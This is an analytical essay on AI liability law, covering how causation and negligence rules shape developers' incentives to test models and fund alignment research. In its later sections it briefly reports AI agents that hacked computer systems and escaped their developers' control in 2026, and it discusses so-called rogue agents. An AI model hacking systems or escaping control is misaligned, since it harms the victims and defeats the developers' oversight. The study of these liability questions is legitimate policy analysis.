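Suppose a developer does not know whether its new model can carry out a serious cyberattack, and there is an even chance that the model is harmless. If it is dangerous, then as in the running example, it has a 10 percent yearly chance of causing a $1,000 million attack without precautions and a 5 percent chance if the developer spends $20 million on them. A $2 million test would show whether the model is dangerous. All other figures here are in millions of dollars a year.

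If the developer pays for all the harm its model does, it gains by testing. Without the test, it would do best to spend 20 on care in case the model is dangerous, for a total expected cost of 45. Testing lets it spend the 20 only if the model is dangerous, which lowers its expected cost to 37, including the cost of the test.

Now suppose that only a test result would convince a court that the model was capable of the attack. The developer pays nothing if it does not test, but still expects to pay 37 if it does. It therefore does not test and takes no care, and its victims bear an expected harm of 50.

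### Immunity for ignorance

Chemical companies faced this choice long before AI developers. Wagner (1997) reports in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals on the market in the 1990s, and partly blames tort law.

Some ignorance about chemicals is unavoidable. Researchers cannot ethically feed people a suspected poison, and they would need about six million animals to show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Other gaps exist only because nobody ran an affordable test. Wagner objected that courts made victims fill both kinds of gap. A company that did no research could generally avoid liability, because neither victims nor the government was likely to do it.

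Companies that investigated their products' risks could not rely on that research to protect them from liability. Some states excused a manufacturer whose research had been state of the art, but others did not, and the plaintiff usually chose where to sue. Even in a state that allowed this defence, a jury might decide that the research had fallen slightly short of the state of the art.

Wagner limited the argument to harms that appear years later and have many possible causes. If a product injures people immediately, or causes a disease that almost nothing else causes, victims can often prove causation without the maker's research. For AI, the argument applies most clearly to untraceable fraud or help with a biological weapon. It is weaker for computer break-ins that leave logs, although the developer usually holds the logs too.

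### Which rules reward finding out?

Economists had been more optimistic. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, compared how different rules affect a firm's decision to learn about a risk before it acts. Under strict liability, the firm makes the right decision about whether to learn, as in the first version of the example, because it bears all the costs that better information would reduce.

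Under negligence, the incentive to test depends on how courts treat ignorance, according to the summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014). If failing to test counts as fault, a developer that doesn't test expects to pay 45, while one that tests and takes due care expects to pay 10 plus the cost of the test. The developer would therefore pay up to 35 for a test, although the information is worth only 10 to society. But if the court considers only whether the developer acted sensibly on what it knew, and sees no need for precautions without a bad test result, a developer that doesn't test expects to pay nothing.

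Wagner objected that Shavell's result for strict liability assumed that victims could get the information they needed elsewhere and win their cases. The objection is right for harms that only the firm can study, because a firm that expects never to pay has no reason to learn about the risk, even under strict liability.

Insurance can also make developers prefer not to test. In the example, an untested developer could take care and buy full cover for a fixed total of 45. If it tested first, it would pay 2 for the test and then have an even chance of paying either 70 or nothing more. A startup that feared the higher bill might choose not to test, even though testing would cost less on average. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a better policy can solve this. The insurer could sell cover before the test for 35, and refund 20 to a developer that found its model dangerous and took care. Each developer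 that tested would then pay 37 in total, including the test, whatever the result.

### The same choice for AI developers

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A developer can use its research to show that it was careful, but the same research may help victims prove causation. If the research shows that the developer knew of the danger, it may also expose the developer to punitive damages.

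Other industries have this problem too, but regulators can require makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods to test or report. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers face no comparable pressure, and that society depends unusually heavily on them to discover the risks because most of the expertise is inside the companies. Still, several developers searched their records and disclosed break-ins in 2026, which shows that concern for reputation or safety can sometimes outweigh the fear of lawsuits. It might not do so when the finding is worse.

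Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would at best partly reduce developers' incentive to avoid studying their models' risks, and might increase it. Juries would still award more to victims of a developer that had known of the danger. And because proof of causation would be enough for victims to win, evidence of causation would be more damaging to the company.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may show that a criminal used the model. Victims will find this harder to prove if the weights are published, so the developer has a reason to publish them even though that is riskier. Under negligence, a jury might find that choice careless, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate that it would not have under strict liability.

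This is a good argument against strict liability that still requires the ordinary proof of causation. It fails if the developer must also pay for attacks of unknown origin, because publishing the weights would then no longer protect the developer from liability.

### If victims need not prove causation

Suppose courts make the developer pay for every attack of unknown origin, and hackers using no AI add their usual 10 percent yearly chance of an attack. Those hackers add 100 to the developer's expected costs whether it tests or not. Its expected total is 145 without the test and 137 with it, so it tests, and society saves the same 8 that the developer does. Dropping proof of causation means the developer no longer gains by avoiding the test, but it also makes the developer pay for attacks its model didn't cause.

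Punitive damages can bring back the reward for not knowing. Suppose juries add 200 in punitive damages to each award if the developer knew that its model was dangerous. Testing then costs the developer an expected 152, so it prefers not to know. Victims no longer need the research to prove causation, but they can still use it to prove guilt. Juries could prevent this by punishing a refusal to test just as severely.

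Proportional liability can also discourage testing, because a court needs evidence to estimate the developer's share of the risk. If the court sets the share at zero when it has no evidence, a developer that didn't test again pays nothing. Wagner suspected that proportional liability might even strengthen the incentive not to test. A court could avoid this by giving an untested model the share typical of untested models. In the example, the developer would then expect to pay 45 without the test and 37 with it, so it would test.

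Easier proof may also reduce what the public learns from lawsuits. Plaintiffs who have to prove fault look for internal emails and evidence of rushed decisions. Adam Raine, a teenager, killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, and the complaint in his case alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Ramakrishnan doubts that easier proof would end such searches, because evidence of bad conduct still raises the award.

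A safe harbour could protect developers that disclose their test results. For example, a law could bar plaintiffs from using published results to claim punitive damages, which would bring the expected cost of testing back to 137. Banning all use of the results would go too far, since victims would lose their best evidence. The law could limit the protection to developers that acted on what they found, so that a company would lose it by publishing a warning and then ignoring it.

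### Liability for not knowing

In *Eliminating General Causation* (1997), the law professor Margaret Berger proposed a more radical change. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove general causation. This is the claim that a product can cause a disease at all, as opposed to the claim that it caused one patient's illness. Berger thought that requiring this proof gave companies a reason not to "test and disclose". She would instead have held them liable for failing to research risks and inform the public about them.

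Under such a rule, a company could have to pay people its product never hurt. Suppose a million people use an untested hair dye, and 500 of them a year develop a particular cancer for other reasons. If the dye is harmless and all 500 can sue, the company pays for 500 cancers it did not cause. The damages also have no natural limit, because they no longer depend on how much harm the product did. The problem would be worse with AI, because people can usually show that they used a hair dye, but anyone with an email account might have received a message written by a particular model.

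The objections are less serious if a company can easily avoid the liability. In the example, the threat of a disproportionate bill of 100 for other hackers' attacks would lead a developer to spend 2 on a test that lets it escape the bill, so it would rarely have to pay. But courts might not agree on how much research is enough. If they wrongly rejected a developer's research in one case out of ten, even a developer with a harmless model would expect to pay 10 a year for attacks by others.

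American courts did not follow Berger. *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases* describes a broad consensus that victims must prove general causation, and defends the courts against their critics. Wagner has continued to argue for change. Wagner (2004) argued that existing laws also penalised firms for revealing harm, and that firms with enough at stake would pay to discredit public research. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, built on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", which uses lawsuits to produce the missing research. This remedy avoids compensating people the product never hurt, but the research comes only after the product has been on sale.

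### A presumption that testing removes

Wagner's 1997 proposal was narrower than Berger's. If a manufacturer had not published a minimum set of tests, a victim would need to show only exposure to the product and a serious illness that it might have caused. The court would then presume causation, and the manufacturer could try to prove that its product was harmless. If the manufacturer had published those tests, the victim would have to prove causation as usual. A manufacturer whose comprehensive tests showed a low risk would be immune, even if later research proved the product harmful.

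Wagner proposed giving companies five to ten years' notice and perhaps capping the damages. Companies could share the cost of tests, but could not simply cite a rival's tests.

Courts have sometimes improvised similar rules. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, although an inspector had warned the hotel three times. Nobody knew how they had drowned. The Supreme Court of California made the hotel disprove causation, partly because its own violation had left the family without a witness. In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), a Missouri court excused gaps in the evidence against a chemical plant that had not installed monitors or recorded its leaks.

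The table applies Wagner's idea to the example. As before, hackers using no AI add a 10 percent chance of an attack, so even a dangerous model accounts for at most half of all attacks.

| Rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Does the developer test? | Care if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof of causation | 0 | 2 | No | 0 |
| Presumption unless tested, then ordinary proof | 145 | 2 | Yes | 0 |
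| Presumption unless tested, then proportional liability | 145 | 37 | Yes | 20 |

The presumption gives the developer an overwhelming reason to test. In the second row, though, the developer publishes a bad result and does nothing about it, because victims still cannot show that its model was more likely than not the cause. Wagner foresaw that a chemical company would face almost no risk of liability after a bad preliminary result, so any follow-up research would probably come from market pressure. Wagner accepted this weakness for the sake of a clear rule. Proportional liability, as in the third row, would make the developer act on the result.

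Publishing results can help people misuse an AI model, which is mostly not a problem with chemicals. If a developer reported that its model was unusually good at breaking into hospital computer systems, hospitals would be warned, but criminals would also learn which model to use. A law could let developers send the details to a government agency and publish only a summary. The agency would have to check that the summary was honest.

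### Tests that find nothing

A developer that must test has a reason to choose a test its model will pass. Suppose a cheaper test costs 1 but detects a dangerous model only one time in five, and a clean result frees the developer from liability. Under the rule in the third row, the cheap test would cost the developer an expected 8, compared with 37 for the accurate one. A dangerous model would usually pass, and the developer would release it without precautions and owe nothing. Society's expected cost, including the harm, would be 48, compared with 45 if the developer skipped the test and took precautions anyway.

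Even a respectable test can reveal little about a product's risks. As a temporary minimum, Wagner suggested a single laboratory test on bacteria that rarely raised false alarms, but such a test can still miss many dangerous chemicals. The equivalent for AI might be a quiz about hacking, given to a model without the tools, time and repeated attempts that a real attacker would have. A company could pass it honestly and learn almost nothing about its model's real hacking ability.

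Wagner wanted a national checklist of tests, ideally drawn up by scientists, so that companies would know exactly what to do. That is harder for AI because a developer can retrain its model or connect it to new tools a month after a test, while a chemical stays the same. Ramakrishnan quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index for 2026 that AI capability was "outpacing the benchmarks designed to measure it". An agency would have to revise the list often, and each revision would make it harder for developers to know whether they were protected. The agency could at least require a new test after any major change to the model.

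Outside evaluators could choose harder tests, but Ramakrishnan points out that they depend on the developers for access and that many of their staff used to work at those companies. A law that guaranteed access would reduce that dependence.

Ramakrishnan also suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for the harm they cause, or that never hire independent investigators. These penalties would apply only after a victim had won a lawsuit, so they would do little about untraceable harm unless the law also relaxed the requirement to prove causation. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would fully overcome the fear of liability, and wants a law that requires developers to investigate and has independent inspectors check that they do.

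Wagner's blanket immunity would be risky for AI, because a developer that had passed its tests would lose nothing by ignoring signs of trouble after release. A safer version would shield the developer only from liability for the dangers that the tests covered, and would end if the developer failed to report new evidence promptly.

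## Would liability without causation raise spending on alignment research?

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. A developer that pays for the harm its models do has a reason to fund this research if its payments fall as its models become safer. Economic models and evidence from medical devices suggest that liability can increase safety research, but that much of the extra money would go to research on failures that had already led to lawsuits.

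### What the research would save

In the running example, a developer that spends $20 million a year on care has a 5 percent yearly chance of causing a $1,000 million attack. Suppose research costing another $30 million a year would cut that chance to 1 percent. Expected harm would fall from $50 million to $10 million a year, so the research would save society more than it costs.

The table shows whether the developer would pay for alignment research. In every row, the developer is assumed to spend 20 on care. Where nobody can trace an attack, hackers using no AI add a further 10 percent chance of one, as before.

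| Rule | Expected payments without the research | Expected payments with it | Does the developer fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, cause known | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Negligence, cause known, due care of 20 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Cause unknown: pays only if "more likely than not" the cause | 0 | 0 | No |
| Cause unknown: pays for every attack | 150 | 110 | Yes |
| Cause unknown: pays in proportion to its risk | 50 | 10 | Yes |
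| Cause unknown: pays a fixed one-third share | 50 | 36.7 | No |
| Cause unknown: pays a flat levy of 50 | 50 | 50 | No |

If attacks are untraceable, the rules affect research much as they affect care. Only proportional liability and liability for every attack give the developer the full saving of 40. Relaxing the causation requirement without removing the fault requirement would not help, because a developer that took due care would still owe nothing.

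But if the developer were liable for every attack, it would still abandon a project worth 120, and the research with it, because yearly costs would be 160 even with the research.

The ordinary standard of proof can also lead a developer to spend too much on research. If other hackers add only a 2 percent risk of attack, the developer is the more likely source of any attack and expects to pay 70 a year in damages. The research would cut the developer's share of the risk to a third, and it would then owe nothing, so it would pay up to 70 for research that prevents 40 of harm.

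### Cheaper precautions or smaller risks

Negligence gives the developer no reason to fund this research because, as Weil argues in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, it lets firms impose "reasonable" risks on other people for free. Negligence does reward research that makes the required precautions cheaper. If a study costing 5 cut the price of those precautions from 20 to 10, the developer would save 10 on precautions under either negligence or strict liability. *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law* compares the two rules for inventions that make accidents less likely and prevention cheaper at the same time. It finds that negligence does better if the invention mainly makes prevention cheaper and the regulator acts first, and that strict liability does better otherwise.

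Courts could raise the standard of care once a new technique exists, but that would not reward the developer that found it. If the technique costs 5 a year to use and the court starts to require it, the developer will have spent 30 on research that adds 5 to its yearly costs and saves it nothing.

*The development of care technology under liability law* (Endres and Bertram, 2006) was among the first economic studies of how liability rules affect the invention of safer technology. In *The Monopolistic Polluter under Environmental Liability Law* (Endres and Friehe, 2011), a polluter can invest in two kinds of technology. "End-of-pipe" technology, such as a scrubber on a chimney, removes pollution after the factory has made it. "Integrated" technology changes the production process so that it makes less pollution.

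Under negligence, a polluter that meets its standard cares mainly about how an invention might change that standard, so it may have no reason to invest in integrated technology. Under strict liability, a polluter weighs much the same things as society would, although a monopolist still produces too little. Endres and Friehe (*Led on the Wrong Track?*) add that negligence can lead firms to choose the wrong kind of technology as well as the wrong amount.

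A filter that blocks a chatbot's dangerous answers resembles the scrubber, and research that makes the model less inclined to give them resembles the integrated technology. A negligence standard would probably favour filters, because a court can easily check whether a developer installed one but would struggle to specify how well a model's goals should match its users' intentions. The advantage of strict liability, however, depends on Endres and Friehe's assumption that the polluter always pays for exactly the harm it caused. When AI harm can't be traced to a particular developer, meeting that assumption would require something like proportional liability.

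The effect of a presumption of causation also depends on how a defendant can rebut it. Under Germany's Environmental Liability Act of 1991, the court presumes that a facility caused the harm if it was capable of doing so. The operator can defeat the presumption by showing that it followed the environmental regulations. As Endres and Friehe explain, this makes the law work much like negligence when the cause is uncertain. An AI law with the same defence would give developers a strong reason to comply but little reason to fund research beyond what compliance required.

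Negligence may even penalise better methods. In *Torts and Innovation*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue that courts judge care against customary practice, which taxes innovators and subsidises firms that copy conventional technology. Suppose a developer replaces the industry's usual safeguards with a new method that cuts its risk from 5 percent to 1 percent. If juries wrongly treat the unfamiliar method as careless half the time, the developer expects to pay 5 a year in damages, while a rival that keeps the usual safeguards pays nothing.

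American courts do not have to follow industry custom, as the tugboat radio case showed, but a jury may still not understand a method nobody else uses. Under strict liability, the jury does not judge the method.

### Research that also helps rivals

Other developers can often copy a successful alignment technique once its inventor publishes it. Suppose the research costs 60 and would save each of two developers 40. Neither would fund it alone, but if they split the cost, each would pay 30 to save 40.

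Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram (2008), in *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change*, found that such spillovers distort the incentive to innovate. Negligence is less sensitive to spillovers than strict liability is if the standard of care is close enough to the right level.

Subsidies can correct this underinvestment in research. *It's all in the Mix!* (Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen, 2012) models two firms whose research makes pollution control cheaper for both. Under strict liability alone, each firm ignores the savings to the other and does too little research. A subsidy that reflects those savings leads both firms to do the right amount. In the AI example, any subsidy above 20 would persuade one developer to fund the whole project.

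In that model, the firm that was better at research needed the larger subsidy, so the government had to know which firm that was. Without that knowledge, it could usually do better with a negligence rule that set required levels of pollution control and technology. An AI law could similarly define reasonable care to include a minimum effort on alignment research, although a developer might meet the requirement by relabelling ordinary work as alignment research.

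Developers can also create a pool themselves. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million, with philanthropic backing. In July 2025, the UK government launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund whose partners include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Both sums are smaller than the $60 million in the example. Friedman proposes that rivals pay the damages a bankrupt developer cannot. This would give developers more reason to contribute to a pool, because each would benefit if the others were safer.

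### Slower launches, slower learning

Liability can also change research by changing when a product reaches the market. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) uses data on the American car market to model a single company developing a self-driving car. The company decides each year how much to invest in safety, and chooses when to launch the car and at what price. It pays a fixed share of the damage from its cars' accidents.

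A larger share of liability makes the cars safer in the long run, because each accident costs the company more. But it also makes the company launch later and sell fewer cars at first. Early safety investment then protects fewer cars, so the company invests less, and its first cars are less safe than they would have been under milder liability. If the share is too large, the company may never develop the car. Dawid and Muehlheusser concluded that putting no extra liability on makers of self-driving cars would be best for society. A well-designed negligence rule encouraged earlier investment without reducing long-run safety, and a minimum safety standard for launch had very similar effects.

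The conclusion depends partly on what the new product replaces. Delaying a self-driving car that could become much safer than human drivers leaves people in more dangerous cars, but delaying a hacking agent does not obviously put anyone in more danger and might give hospitals time to fix their software. Car buyers in the model also bear some of the cost of accidents, so they will pay for safety even if liability is weak, but a company whose computers are hacked by an AI agent may never have bought anything from the agent's developer.

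Other models of self-driving cars and robots favour strict liability. De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021), in *Car accidents in the age of robots*, found that making both human drivers and manufacturers strictly liable led to more efficient research than a negligence rule did and favoured the adoption of self-driving cars. *Liability for Robots* recommends that manufacturers pay for accidents in which neither the robot's operator nor the victim was negligent, which would encourage them to develop safer robots. Ordinary precautions fail to prevent these accidents, so new research would have to address them.

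### What liability did to research in other industries

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At average liability costs, liability was associated with 15 percent more spending on product research relative to firm size. At very high costs, it was associated with less spending. Because they compared different firms at one time, the association may partly reflect firms that did more research also making riskier products. They also counted all product research, including work unrelated to safety.

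If the same pattern held for AI, the amount developers had to pay would matter as much as the liability rule. Proportional liability might keep payments at a level that encourages research, while liability for every attack might raise them beyond it.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was fighting mass litigation over one kind of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that kind. Such litigation lasted about seven years on average. Other firms that made the same kind of device also became less likely to apply, by about half as much. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the decline did not spread to other kinds of device.

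The firms did not cut back on patents. During litigation they were more likely to file safety patents, which Galasso and Luo identified by words such as "safe" or "failure", and these made up a larger share of the firms' patents in the affected technology. After litigation, both measures returned to their earlier levels. Devices that the firms introduced during and after litigation also had fewer reports of deaths and injuries, although Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device.

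This is fairly good evidence that lawsuits can redirect research towards safety, but weaker evidence for a lasting effect, since the extra safety research stopped when the lawsuits did. Lawsuits also gave firms a reason to delay improvements, because victims' lawyers may present a redesign as proof that the original was defective. An AI developer that retrained a model after a lawsuit could face the same argument.

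From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept some reports of medical device problems, covering about 100 product categories, in an unpublished database. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but the unpublished ones had no effect. Even if the rule on causation favored plaintiffs, liability would probably do little for alignment research if developers' incident records stayed private.

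### When suppliers walk away

Liability had a much worse effect on research into medical implants. DuPont, a large chemical company, supplied a polymer to Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants. After many of the implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont because it could still pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that many suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of all kinds of implants.

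Galasso and Luo found that patents on implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, fell by 36 percent relative to patents on other medical devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. DuPont's research on polymers did not slow down, since implants were a small part of its business. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later. By one estimate, the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but that figure does not account for injuries that may have been avoided because there were fewer implants.

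A frontier developer that had to pay for its customers' accidents might likewise refuse to serve hospitals or robot makers. Those customers would do less safety research of their own, and the developer would have no added reason to do any. Galasso and Luo expected this problem where large companies supply general-purpose inputs to small firms that may go bankrupt, and named AI as an example. The comparison with DuPont is weaker for uses that bring in much of a developer's revenue. If coding agents do, for instance, the developer cannot drop them as easily as DuPont could drop implants, so it has more reason to make them safer.

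### Easy fixes and deeper ones

Safety research can also increase without any change in the law. In October 2009 a medical centre in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans, because it had set the scanners wrongly. Other overdoses came to light, and patients and hospitals became more worried about radiation. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) finds that patents on ways to control radiation then more than doubled relative to patents on other features of the same types of machine. Firms that had no part in the accidents also responded.

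Much of the work was easy. Scanner makers added alerts and better dose controls, many of them through new industry standards. But they also revived a method of building images that the industry had shelved long before. It was slower and initially gave worse pictures, but it allowed far lower doses than adjusting the existing machines could.

Hospitals were willing to pay for safer scanners, so each maker could profit from its research. Customers may similarly push AI developers to fix a coding agent that deletes their files. They have less reason to pay for an agent that is less likely to hack strangers, so liability matters more for preventing that kind of harm.

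The second lesson is that the effect of liability depends on what is technically possible. In Galasso and Luo's model, greater concern about safety increases total research if much safer products are feasible, but can reduce it if existing products are already nearly as safe as they can be. Scanner makers already had a promising method available. If alignment researchers know of methods that need only money and effort, liability could speed up their development. If nobody knows how to make very capable models reliable, developers may respond mainly by releasing fewer of them or by spending more on lawyers.

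### What AI companies changed after the chatbot lawsuits

AI companies' responses to lawsuits have so far mostly resembled the scanner alerts. In August 2025 Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. The following month OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents limit when a teenager can use ChatGPT and can alert parents to signs of acute distress. Character.AI's ban on open-ended conversations for minors followed in October.

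OpenAI also changed the model. In October 2025 it said that more than 170 mental health experts had helped it improve ChatGPT's responses to users in distress, and that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65 to 80 percent. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o, the model at issue in several lawsuits, from ChatGPT, though it said few users still chose it.

Training a model to respond well to a suicidal user is alignment work in a narrow sense. It deals with a failure that the company already knew about and could measure, and it does not necessarily make a hacking agent safer. We also can't credit all of this work to liability, because the company was under pressure from the Federal Trade Commission's investigation and the publicity about the deaths.

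It is even harder to tell whether the lawsuits raised spending on alignment research in general, because developers publish little about their spending on it. A company may count the same project as safety work or as product development, since a model that follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. Spending pledges are also hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

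### Which failures would get the money?

A developer that responds only to expected liability payments will rank research projects by how much they reduce those payments. Suppose two projects each cost $20 million a year. One improves a filter, cutting the yearly chance of a familiar kind of attack that does $1 billion of harm from 5 percent to 2 percent. The other halves a 0.1 percent yearly chance that the model does $100 billion of harm in an unprecedented way. The first prevents $30 million of expected harm a year and the second prevents $50 million. But if the developer has $1 billion in assets, the first saves it $30 million a year and the second only $500,000, because the developer cannot lose more than it owns.

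The difference grows if the research takes years to pay off. Suppose the research that saves 40 pays off only after five years, and each year the developer has a 20 percent chance of going bankrupt or selling its business and leaving its liabilities behind. Its chance of benefiting from the research is then about one in three, so the expected saving falls to about 13.

A presumption of causation would add a strong incentive to keep records. If a developer spent 15 on logs and ways to identify its models' output, and could then disprove its part in the other hackers' attacks, it would save 100 a year, whereas the alignment research saves only 40. A developer with enough money and staff would do both, but one short of either would keep the records first. Good logs would also help investigators. Proportional liability would give a developer less reason to keep records, because it would already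 be paying for about the right amount of harm.

Weil's punitive damages for near misses would change this ranking, because research that made a disaster less likely would then reduce what the developer paid after smaller accidents. Ammann (2024), in *Post series on "Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk from AI"*, links to a post by Weil on how technical safety researchers could help put such damages into practice. Courts would need experts to estimate how much worse an accident could have been, so the rule might also create a market for that kind of research.

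### Racing and leaving

Competition can cancel the saving from research. Suppose the research that costs 30 and saves 40 would delay a release, and the developer would lose 50 in sales to a faster rival. The research would leave the developer 40 worse off, so the developer would skip it. Holding both companies strictly liable would not remove the temptation to skip it, because each would still gain by releasing first while the other waited. The delay would be worthwhile only if the research cut expected payments by more than 80. Galasso and Luo cite a 2013 argument by Baumann and Heine that punitive damages could offset the pressure to launch new products too early.

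The race would be harder to slow if some rivals were beyond the law's reach. A developer that moved its offices abroad but kept selling in a country could usually still be sued there, so moving alone would give it little protection. A foreign developer that published its model's weights and owned nothing in the country would have less to fear from lawsuits. Strict domestic rules might then shift some research to places where victims could not collect damages, much as foreign implant makers continued their work while American ones lost their suppliers.

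If a developer left the industry, some alignment research would probably stop, because work on the most capable models requires access to them. The developer's models would also stop adding to the danger. The loss of research would matter most if a careful company left and its customers moved to a careless one. That is more likely under fixed market-share liability or liability for every attack than under proportional liability.

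## What do current laws and proposals require of AI developers?

As of early December 2026, none of the main laws and bills on AI liability would let a victim win without connecting the harm to a particular developer's model. Several remove the need to prove fault, and a few make causation easier to prove. The table covers the most important texts.

| Text | Status | What the victim must prove about fault or defect | What the victim must prove about causation | Who is liable |
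|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Law, for products marketed from 9 December 2026 | A defect, which the court may presume | That the defect caused the damage, which the court may also presume | Manufacturers, including makers of components |
| EU draft AI liability directive | Dropped in 2025 | Fault | That the AI's output caused the damage | Whoever was at fault |
| Brazil's bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Whatever the existing codes require | The causal link, unless the judge reverses the burden of proof | Whoever the existing codes make liable |
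| AI LEAD Act (US) | Introduced in September 2025 | Carelessness, a defect or a broken warranty | The causal link, which a court may sometimes infer | Developers, and sometimes deployers |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Announced in October 2026 | That a developer lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known its agent could hack | That the hacking caused the loss | Developers and operators of agents |
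| CLAIM Act (US) | Discussion draft, October 2026 | No carelessness | That the developer's agent caused the harm | Developers |
| Rhode Island Senate Bill 358 | State bill | No carelessness, but conduct that would be a tort if a human did it | That this conduct caused the harm | Developers |
| ARCH Act | Model bill, July 2026 | Nothing | That a frontier model caused a catastrophe | Every frontier developer that contributed to the model |
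| Illinois Senate Bill 3444 | State bill, 2026 | Recklessness or intent, if the developer published safety reports | The causal link | Developers |

The European directive, the Brazilian bill, the AI LEAD Act and the ARCH Act neither cap damages nor require insurance. A victim could therefore win full damages and still collect little from a developer that had run out of money.

### Europe's new rules protect people, not companies

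Of the texts in the table, only the European Union's product liability directive is already law. Under the directive, a manufacturer owes damages for a defective product however careful it was, and courts can presume the defect or the causal link in technically complex cases.

Courts must also presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence a judge ordered it to disclose, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A developer therefore gains little by hiding a bad test result, but it might still gain by never running the test, because it would have no result to withhold.

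The directive does much less for victims of hacking and fraud. Only individuals can claim, so a hacked company such as Hugging Face cannot. Individuals can claim for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work, but not for money lost to a scam. Even if a scam victim could claim, the presumptions would not help if three chatbots were equally likely to have written the email, because no single chatbot is likely to have written it.

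A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody had the scientific or technical knowledge to discover the defect at the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI because existing tests may be unable to detect a model's dangerous behaviour. It also discourages research into better tests, because a developer that discovered how to detect a flaw would lose the defence for its later models.

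The draft AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, addressed a different gap. The victim of a careless developer often cannot show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. The draft would have let courts presume the link between the developer's fault and the AI's output once the victim had proved the fault and shown that the output caused the damage. This would have given developers a reason to take care, but victims would still have needed to know which AI system had harmed them. The Commission abandoned the draft in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

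### Brazil's bill could reverse the burden of proof

The first version of Brazil's bill 2338/2023 would have made suppliers and operators of high-risk AI liable without fault, and would have presumed fault for other systems. The Senate replaced these rules with references to the consumer and civil codes and sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies. Under the consumer code, a company pays for harm from a defective product without proof of fault, and bystanders injured by the product count as consumers. The company is not liable if a third party alone was to blame, a defence that integral risk liability would not allow.

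The Senate's version has stronger rules on evidence. It requires judges to reverse the burden of proof in the victim's favour if the victim is in a much weaker position than the company, or if the way the AI works makes the requirements for liability excessively burdensome to prove. Causation is one of those requirements, so a judge could order a developer to prove that its model did not cause a break-in.

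This comes closest of these texts to liability without proof of causation, but its effect would depend on what victims had to show first. If anyone who received a scam email could sue any developer, the rule would work like the sweeping presumption of causation that Fábio Lucarelli proposed for pollution. A judge would more likely ask for some evidence that the defendant's model was involved, which would leave victims of untraceable fraud no better off. Under either reading, developers would have a strong reason to keep complete logs.

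### The White House prefers existing law

The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on liability under existing law. Eastland reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI policy lead, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. But according to The Fulcrum, a White House policy framework from earlier in 2026 opposed holding developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. The administration therefore seems to support liability more for harm caused by agents that go wrong than for harm caused by criminals using models.

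Existing law mostly leaves a hacked company with a negligence claim, because the main hacking statute requires intent. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not use that statute to bring charges over the 2026 break-ins. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, disagreed, arguing that after several such incidents no company can say it did not know what its agents might do. That argument would help a victim prove negligence or recklessness, but it is less convincing as proof of intent, since a company can know that an escape is possible and still try to prevent it.

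Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that accounts of the summer's hacks would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison also matters for civil claims, because an employer generally pays for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and supervised them, and no such rule clearly covers AI agents. Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

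### Bills on rogue agents

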